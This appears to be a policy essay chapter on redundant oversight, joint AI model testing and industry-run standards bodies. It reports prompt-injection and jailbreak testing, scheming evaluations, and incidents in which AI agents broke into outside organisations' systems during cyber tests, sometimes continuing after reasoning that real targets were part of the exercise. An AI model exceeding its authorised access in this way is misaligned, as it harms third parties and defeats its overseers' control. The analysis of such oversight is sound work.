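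Giving one agency the duty to act on a warning also has a drawback if other agencies stop looking. The American political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, that the overlap that reformers dismiss as waste can make a system more reliable than any of its parts. If two agencies each miss 20 per cent of plots, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent.

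Landau's argument depends on that independence. Suppose that for one plot in ten both agencies are watching the wrong country, as the CIA and NCTC were in December 2009, and that their other misses are unrelated. If each agency still misses 20 per cent of plots overall, about 11 per cent are now missed by both. The second agency helps less than it seemed to, but a government would still miss more plots without it.

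Another political scientist, Scott Sagan, went further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that extra protection can make a system less safe. At nuclear sites, for example, additional guards might share a weakness or include a traitor (common-mode error), do less because others are on duty (social shirking), or encourage managers to take more risks (overcompensation).

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with guards who keep 85 or 95 per cent of their effectiveness each time a colleague joins. Treating the guards as independent gives these chances that at least one of them stops an attack:

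| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% per added guard | Each keeps 95% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps in every column, but adding a sixth leaves the site defenceless in the first column and does almost no harm in the others. Bunn found the first column's pattern implausible because so many sites employ large guard forces, and noted that no public data showed the true pattern. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three effects, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that an effect is possible, but it can't measure how much real guards shirk.

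The last minutes before the Washington collision provide some evidence for both sides. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he could see the airliner and would avoid it. The controller, who was handling up to 12 aircraft, then expected the helicopter to stay clear. The airliner's crew could hear the controller's half of the exchange, which may have reassured them, though the investigators couldn't establish whether they were listening. Each protection could have weakened the next, much as Sagan feared, although nobody was lazy.

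But the tower had also given up a protection it could have kept. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were on duty to split the jobs. A second controller would have reduced his workload and also watched the two aircraft, which is the kind of redundancy Landau defended.

Overlap between agencies is easier to defend in detecting a danger than in responding to it. Two agencies can both search for plots, as long as one of them has the duty to resolve each lead that either finds. If that agency misses its deadline, the case can go to a named superior, so the system doesn't depend on one office staying alert.

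Governments could also test how much their agencies rely on one another. Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, and having people independent of the guard force design them. An inspector could similarly send a fictional warning to several agencies at once and record how long it took for one to act. The inspector could then ask the others whether they had missed the warning or assumed it was another agency's responsibility.

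## Joint testing of AI models and who answers for the result

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test those models before release. Governments and outside firms now test many of them too. As with two agencies searching for the same plot, a second tester helps most when it misses different things from the first, and its findings prevent harm only if someone is required to act on them.

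Several organisations can test one AI model in parallel, each working separately, or run a single joint test and put their names to one report. Developers can also test each other's models, pay a contractor to do the testing, or let an outside evaluator work inside the company.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | What the testers can see | Who signs the result | Who can delay release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
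| Parallel tests | Each tester | Whatever the developer allows each of them | Each tester separately | The developer |
| Joint test | The participants together | The same models and results | The participants together | Nobody, if the exercise only studies methods |
| Developers testing each other | The developer doing the testing | The rival's public model, with some safeguards relaxed | The developer doing the testing | Nobody, if the model is already on sale |
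| Contracted test | The developer and the contractor | What the contract allows | Depends on the contract | The developer |
| Evaluator inside the company | The evaluator and the developer | Selected internal models, data, code and staff | The evaluator, where it may publish | The developer |

Outside evaluators depend heavily on the developer's goodwill. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the largest companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

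### Three exercises by a network of governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a joint board for testing AI. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States and Singapore. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, when the name changed.

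The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first joint testing exercise, a trial run on one model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents it as a proof of concept for testing across borders. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

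The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as opening files or sending email. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States belongs to the network, but Seah and colleagues do not name it among the participants.

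The fraud and leakage part used 158 tasks, half for each risk. Some were requests to do something harmful. Others were innocent jobs with a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read, or with an important detail missing, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a document. An agent failed if it helped a fraudster or refused an innocent job.

The graders read the full record of each agent's steps as well as its final answer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made in the process.

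Members brought knowledge that others lacked. They translated the tasks into eight languages, including French and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. Kenya also wrote ten new fraud tasks. A single agency in London or Singapore would have struggled to judge an agent's answers in all eight languages, so this example supports the first premise of the case for joint boards.

The exercise was less varied in other ways. The other 148 tasks came from public datasets. Singapore ran the main tests with one software tool, although France and South Korea also tried variations. Most of the nine participants listed on the cover were interpreting results from a single set of tests, though a reader might assume that each had checked every model separately.

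Seah and colleagues say that the aim was more to improve testing methods than to measure the models, and the lessons they report are practical. For some datasets, a language model had previously simulated the agent's tools, and its replies varied between runs. The participants replaced it with fixed, hand-written tools so that they could compare agents fairly across languages. They also used two AI judges, because the second exercise had used only one. The models are labelled A to D in this part of the report, which is reasonable in a study of methods, but it means no developer has to answer for a poor result.

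Governments have also cooperated on a joint text, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but independent experts controlled the content. The report describes disagreements without attributing them to named members. For example, it says that some experts find it implausible that people might lose control of AI systems, some think it likely, and others consider it a modest risk worth attention because the harm would be so severe. Readers can see how wide the disagreement is but can't question whoever holds a given view, as with the 2021 summary on the origins of COVID-19.

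### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day. Both companies tested models already on sale and relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

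| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Willingness to help a user do harm | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude Opus 4; OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were similarly cautious |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| OpenAI | Keeping to the system's instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
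| OpenAI | Resisting tricks that get round safety training | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Avoiding false statements | The Claude models refused as many as 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements |
| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were "aligned as well or better than our own models overall". A company has little commercial reason to praise a rival, so this finding is easier to believe than a finding in favor of Anthropic's own models would have been. The two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, but each published its own report, so they could correct each other's mistakes without having to agree on wording.

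Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its main testing software for Claude, and it made OpenAI's models use tools in an unfamiliar format. This is probably why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in tool use in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions had a similar weakness, because they reused prompts that people had developed by attacking particular models, and the other models might have had different weak points. An outsider brings fresh tests but knows less about the model, which resembles the tension between independence and competence among intelligence analysts.

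The choice of method also affected how models compared within one company's testing. In Anthropic's main tests, o3 often did better than the Claude models. Anthropic then ran another AI auditor 50 times on each model, with no list of situations to explore, and o3 no longer had an advantage.

### Whether the second tester found anything new

Neither company identified a serious fault in its own models that it had learned about only through the other's tests. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It also valued tests in areas it had paid less attention to, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Bowman and colleagues said OpenAI's results had taught Anthropic about limitations in its own models, but did not say which of these were new to the company. OpenAI found that the Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful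 requests phrased as questions about the past, but Anthropic may already have known this.

The evidence that joint testing finds new faults is therefore weaker than the publicity suggests. A developer also has a reason to say it already knew about a fault, because admitting otherwise would make its own testing look poor. To address this, each developer could give a third party a sealed list of known faults before the other begins testing.

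Such a list would also allow a rough estimate of how many faults both testers had missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the developer lists 40 faults and the outsider then finds 30, of which 20 are on the list. The outsider has found half of the developer's faults. If the two searches were independent and all faults were equally easy to find, the outsider's 30 are probably about half of all the faults in the model, which puts the total at about 60. The two testers have found 50 between them, so they have both missed about ten.

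Now suppose both testers had used the same public tests, and 28 of the outsider's 30 faults were also on the other tester's list. The same calculation gives a total of about 43 faults, of which the testers have found 42. The model would look almost fully examined, even if the public tests had missed a whole class of faults.

### Shared tests and AI graders

Shared tests make results easier to compare and save small agencies from having to write all their own. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third exercise as an effort to align the participants' approaches. OpenAI said that more standardized testing software would make future cross-tests easier. Anthropic has released some of its test materials for others to use, which it considers easier to expand than close coordination between companies. But if every tester uses the same materials,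 they will also share any mistakes in them.

AI graders carry the same risk. Developers use them because people can't read thousands of long conversations. In Anthropic's tests, Claude played the simulated users, tested rival models and graded the results. It usually didn't know which model it was grading, which limits deliberate favouritism. It could still miss a kind of harm that Claude models in general don't recognise, and this would affect every score.

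OpenAI found a clear example of grader error in its own testing. It put 60 forbidden requests to each model in about 20 variations and measured how well the model resisted the most harmful tenth of the attempts. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. Researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked a model down for steering the user towards something harmless, which the Claude models did more often.

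A score that covers only the worst answers can magnify a grader's errors. In a simplified version of the test, a model gives 1,200 answers, of which 30 are harmful. The score covers the worst tenth, or 120 answers. Since 90 of those are safe, the model should score 75 per cent. If the grader wrongly marks another 30 safe answers as harmful, the score falls to 50 per cent, although the grader misjudged only 2.5 per cent of all the answers. Every outside tester who used that grader would repeat the mistake.

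The network's use of two AI judges is a sensible precaution, and it could show how much their errors overlap. Suppose each judge is wrong on a tenth of the 158 tasks. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only one or two tasks. If both were wrong on eight, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.45, and under the effective-number formula they would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

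Human graders were supposed to check the AI judges' verdicts, but in the third exercise they could refer to those verdicts while making their own. If the verdicts anchored the graders, as the first figure in a draft can anchor a board, the exercise understated how often the AI judges were wrong. It would be easy to hide the verdicts until the human graders had recorded their own.

### An attempt to repeat the cross-tests

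In September 2026, Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding deal to test each other's commercial models, with neither keeping the other's data. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal had reached the contract stage and then fallen through.

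Rai based her account on a report in The Information, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The headline fits either version, but the report introduces the idea as a possible solution from "the recent past", which suggests that the talks had already stopped. Ehsan argues that voluntary safety agreements are bound to run into this kind of trouble. One failed deal is weak evidence for that, especially since the same two companies had completed a voluntary exercise the year before.

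Even if the companies had signed, neither could have delayed the other's releases, because the deal covered only models already on sale. They might still have found faults in time to protect later users. To catch problems before release, each company would have to show its unreleased models to its main competitor.

### The American testing centre

Developers can more easily share unreleased models with a government tester because it doesn't compete with them. The US tester, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main duties stayed much the same. CAISI would continue to evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and coordinate testing with other agencies.

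The institute had set up a joint body for that last task in November 2024, the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The institute chaired the taskforce, which included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and jointly assess risks in fields such as nuclear security, biology and cyberattacks. The members had different expertise. A civilian AI tester is unlikely to know which details about a nuclear weapon are secret, and a weapons laboratory may know little about getting round a model's safeguards.

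In May 2026 the centre, which already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The following month, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that White House officials had told the centre to take down the announcement and stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. Some officials complained that the order gave another group work the centre was already doing. Analysts thought companies might worry that national-security officials would slow the release of models they considered risky.

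The centre later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

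By 8 November the centre still had no permanent leader and was publishing no research, according to the Associated Press. Its director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was filling in. Two former officials said the White House arrangement was informal. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

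There are reasonable arguments for bringing the centre closer to the White House. It could gain influence and money, and a White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some test results should also stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model helps attackers could itself help them.

The arrangement makes accountability harder, though. If the centre missed a serious danger, its acting director, the commerce secretary and two White House officials could each say that another had been in charge. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Without those reports, a congressional committee may not know what to ask. The government could give the committee the full results in private, and publish only the names of the models the centre had tested and whether their developers had responded to its findings.

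The informal reporting line also raises the possibility of political pressure, as in the dispute over the memo on Tren de Aragua. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. They offered no example, and outsiders have little chance of finding one now that publication has stopped.

### The tests run by Irregular

The hardest recent case on responsibility involves Irregular, a Tel Aviv contractor that builds imitation computer networks in which developers can test how well their models carry out cyberattacks. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that some of these networks had been open to the real internet, and that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had used the connection to enter the systems of outside organisations. These cases were separate from the breach of Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents found their own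 way out of a test.

The companies described the fault in different words:

| Company | Its explanation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular left the machines open to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no access |
| OpenAI | Irregular accidentally gave a model live internet access, and the model broke into a website |
| Meta | Irregular misconfigured the test environment |
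| Irregular | The incidents had the same cause in the test environment, and involved no escape from a secure system and no "sophisticated cyber action" |

Anthropic's wording suggests that both sides made wrong assumptions, while Meta's blames the contractor. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* nevertheless reads Anthropic's statement as blaming Irregular too. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company’s system* reports that Meta told the BBC it was still gathering details.

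Irregular didn't dispute that its environment was at fault, but it was less open about the extent of the problem. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked whether other clients had been affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and gave no details. A week later the company published a review of what had gone wrong, but it left out how many times a test had ended in an attack on a real system, as The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) points out. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of making several break-ins sound like one. The three developers' disclosures add up to at least five break-ins.

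Anthropic gave the fullest account. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, about one in 23,500, led to break-ins at three organisations. An auditor who sampled 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of them. Automatic monitoring of outside connections would have been a much better safeguard than spot checks.

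Responsibility depends on how the model behaved as well as on what caused the open connection. In four of the six runs, the model carried on after finding evidence that it had entered a real organisation's system. In two of those four, it reasoned that the organisation must be part of the exercise. Irregular could have closed the connection, but only Anthropic could change how its model responded to such evidence. Separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute also suggest that the models' behaviour mattered. Digital Trends reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions online 19 times in 122 runs of those tests.

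Thompson's advice to describe a failure narrowly is useful here. An investigator who asks who caused the break-ins will hear about the contractor, the developer and the model. More specific questions have clearer answers:

- Who had to confirm, before each run, that the network was closed?
- Who was watching for outside connections, and could that person stop the test?
- Who had to tell the organisations whose systems the models had entered?
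- Who had to warn Irregular's other clients?

The public statements don't name anyone who had these duties. Irregular is the obvious choice for the first, since it built the environment, and for the last, since only it knew all its clients. The developer is a better choice for the second, because it knows what its model can do and can refuse to start. A contract could assign the third to either company, as long as it named one. A developer that hires another company to isolate a dangerous test should still have to check that the isolation works.

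The case also shows how errors become correlated across an industry. Three rival developers had hired the same outside specialist, so a single kind of mistake affected all three.

### Evaluators inside the company

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and ask engineers why they made a decision, whereas a contractor may see only the finished model.

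Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it examines. Accenture's work may be rigorous, but a hostile report could put more than its evaluation fee at risk. Anthropic is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove that particular conflict.

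OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can see some of the same code, training data and unfinished models as its own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
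- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI carries out late in training.

OpenAI has protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These address some of the concerns about the independence of outside evaluators that Huo (2026) raises in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Huo also questions the state of the science, and better access can't fully make up for weak tests.

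Giving several evaluators separate assignments makes it easier to see who was responsible for a missed problem. It also leaves most questions with only one outside reviewer. Apollo and METR overlap somewhat on monitoring, but if Goodfire misreads a model's internal workings, the other three evaluators may have no reason to notice. OpenAI could address this by occasionally giving two evaluators the same question and comparing their answers before either sees the other's.

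None of the four assignments covers whether a model as a whole is safe enough to release. Each evaluator could truthfully report no serious problem in its own area while all of them missed a danger that fell outside those areas. OpenAI still decides whether to release the model, and it could name one executive to answer every finding in writing before release. If the evaluators could publish those answers, a legislature or court would at least know whom to question.

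## Standards bodies run by the AI developers they cover

The evaluators who work inside OpenAI and Anthropic use tests that they and the companies agree on, so the tests can differ considerably between developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to form their own body to write common rules for testing. Its members would be competitors judging their own industry. They know more than anyone about how their models work and fail, but strict standards would cost them all money, and they would all benefit if nobody could blame them after an accident.

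### When competitors would vote for a strict rule

Suppose three developers are considering a safety test that would cost each of them $30 million. Each developer that adopts it cuts the industry's chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points. An accident at one developer would do $5 billion of damage to the public and hurt all three developers, because customers would trust AI less.

| Cost of an accident to each company | Expected saving if it adopts the test alone | Expected saving to each if all three adopt it | How the companies vote |
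|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 million | $60 million | All for the rule |
| $300 million | $6 million | $18 million | All against the rule |

In the top row, no company would pay $30 million to save $20 million, but each would gain from a rule that bound all three. An industry body is useful here because it stops members from free-riding on one another. In the bottom row, the companies unanimously reject a rule that would cost them $90 million in total and save the public $300 million on average. Their agreement is little evidence of whether the rule is worth having, because all three ignore the public's loss.

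How strict an industry's standards are depends partly on how much one company's accident would harm the others. A public regulator can increase that harm, for example by threatening the whole industry with tougher rules.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wanted industry to provide most of its funding, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had started to meet as a working group by then, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構*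 (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reports that their talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies in September to coordinate on testing.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

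Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* passes on more of the plan. The authority would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define what developers' voluntary safety commitments require in practice;
- set qualifications for the auditors who examine models and developers.

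The working group reportedly considered two former White House officials for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both have the right expertise, but METR is one of the evaluators working inside OpenAI, so Barnes would be advising a body that decides who is qualified to do the kind of work METR does.

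The group hadn't agreed whether the authority should test models itself. Some members wanted it to, because they thought the government's centre lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. The centre's small budget supports their view. But an authority that wrote the standards, approved the auditors and ran its own tests would have little reason to look for dangers its standards had missed. Auditors who needed its approval might hesitate to contradict its results. Developers would also have to show unreleased models to a body run by their competitors, a problem the cross-tests had avoided.

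The authority would avoid most of these conflicts by leaving testing to others, but the shortage of testers would remain. It could instead collect money from developers and pay independent organisations to test, as long as it didn't control what they published.

Stan notes that the plan sets out no enforcement powers. The authority's legal status is also unclear. At least one news aggregator said in October that the authority had formally launched, but no company statement or established outlet appears to confirm this, so as of early December 2026 it is safer to treat the authority as a plan.

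The companies already share a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The founders promised in their launch statement (Google's *Frontier Model Forum*) to advance technical evaluations and develop a public library of solutions. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum says it identifies best practices, advances research and helps organisations share information.

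Members can ignore the Forum's advice. The new authority would have more influence if it decided who counts as a qualified auditor, especially if customers, insurers or legislators later required an audit.

### What FINRA can do to a broker

The companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, as their model. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it, so expulsion can close a business. FINRA can also fine firms and bar individuals from the industry. Its by-laws require more governors from outside the industry than from inside it and reserve some seats for small firms.

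The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that still objects can go to court. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A standards authority with no public supervisor could penalise only companies that had agreed to its rules by contract, and those companies could leave when the contract allowed.

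The history of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows why supervision matters. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers could quote share prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. A dealer who offered to buy at $20 would therefore sell at $20.25 or more, though $20.125 was possible. The extra eighth would cost a buyer of 1,000 shares $125.

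The National Association of Securities Dealers was supposed to police Nasdaq dealers, who also had considerable influence over it. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to enforce its rules, and it agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. Two academics had earlier noticed that dealers rarely quoted many stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, a sign of possible collusion. They could see this because the price quotes were on record. Outsiders could find a similar pattern in AI testing only if developers or auditors published comparable results.

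FINRA's record is mixed. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used its disciplinary database to study more than a million advisers. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many soon found work at another firm. We can't tell from these figures how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, but the public can use such data to examine its work in some detail.

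Supervision doesn't catch everything either. A review commissioned by FINRA in 2009 found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar fraud, but had missed chances to investigate. The SEC's inspector general later reported that some of the SEC's own examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997. As with the warnings about Flight 253, two organisations had reason to act and neither did in time.

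*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The Nasdaq case supports this conclusion, though the Stanford case shows that the public overseer's work also needs to be checked.

### How nuclear operators judge one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. The operators are in the top row of the table in the worked example.

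INPO sends teams that include staff from other plants to watch operators at work, then gives each plant a confidential rating. Rees describes how the institute's president presented the results to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive with a poor rating had to sit among colleagues whose companies his plant was putting at risk. An insurer owned by the operators also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

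Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left. Rees concluded that the institute's influence depended partly on the regulator behind it.

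Nuclear plants became more reliable. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, and operators were gaining experience. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it to compare with.

The institute and the NRC also shared a serious failure. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over years in which both organisations visited the plant.

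INPO keeps its evaluations private, which makes it easier for operators to admit mistakes but prevents the public from learning how INPO rated the local plant. There is still some accountability, because NRC staff can read the evaluation reports at the plants.

AI developers would find this model hard to copy because they compete with one another. In the 1980s most electric utilities had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by teaching one another how to run a plant. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill noticed the same difficulty when it considered a similar institute for oil companies, which also compete. It also thought the oil industry's main trade association was poorly suited to host a safety body because the association lobbied for the industry.

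| Body | Must companies belong? | What it can do to a member | Who can step in if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes, nearly all brokers that serve the public | Fine, suspend or expel | The SEC |
| INPO | No law requires it, but every operator belongs | Rate it privately and press its executives or board | The NRC |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Advise it | No designated body |
| Planned AI authority | Not settled | Not settled | No public supervisor in the current plan |

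In July, before the federal plan stalled, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the success of a FINRA-style body would depend on its design. The version now under discussion has industry members, as FINRA does, but so far it lacks the compulsory membership and public supervision that give FINRA most of its power.

### Who gets to write the standards

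Supporters of an industry body can reasonably argue that governments are too slow. David Robinson, who recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that developers now produce new generations of models within weeks of each other. A test that took a regulator a year to approve could no longer suit the models on sale. Hassabis argued that substantial industry funding would attract better technical staff and pay for the computing that large tests need. According to etnet, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would welcome a federal framework but thinks the leading developers must set up a standards body even if the federal government won't help.

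Robinson, however, calls self-policing "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026). Legally binding standards could still change quickly if a legislature required developers to pass an approved test and let a technical body update the details, subject to a public agency's veto.

There is also a case for keeping standards away from politicians. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The dismissal of the National Intelligence Council's leaders in 2025 makes political control a serious concern. But a standards body with public members, funded by a guaranteed levy, could keep some distance from both the president and the developers.

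Smaller developers have a different complaint, that the largest ones would control the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them. Cohere has since joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing an international declaration that commits its signatories to common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign it. Cohere's decision to sign fits Gomez's argument, since he does not object to having standards.

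Mild standards can endanger the public, but strict ones can also do harm by excluding competitors. If a test costs $30 million, a developer with $30 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while one with $100 million spends 30 per cent. The authority could limit this effect by charging fees in proportion to revenue or by testing only models above a certain level of capability.

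In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered an effort by makers of steel electrical conduit to keep plastic conduit out of an influential private safety code. The steel makers raised concerns about fire safety, which can be sincere even when they also serve a company's interests. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that the steel makers were not immune from antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrain competition.

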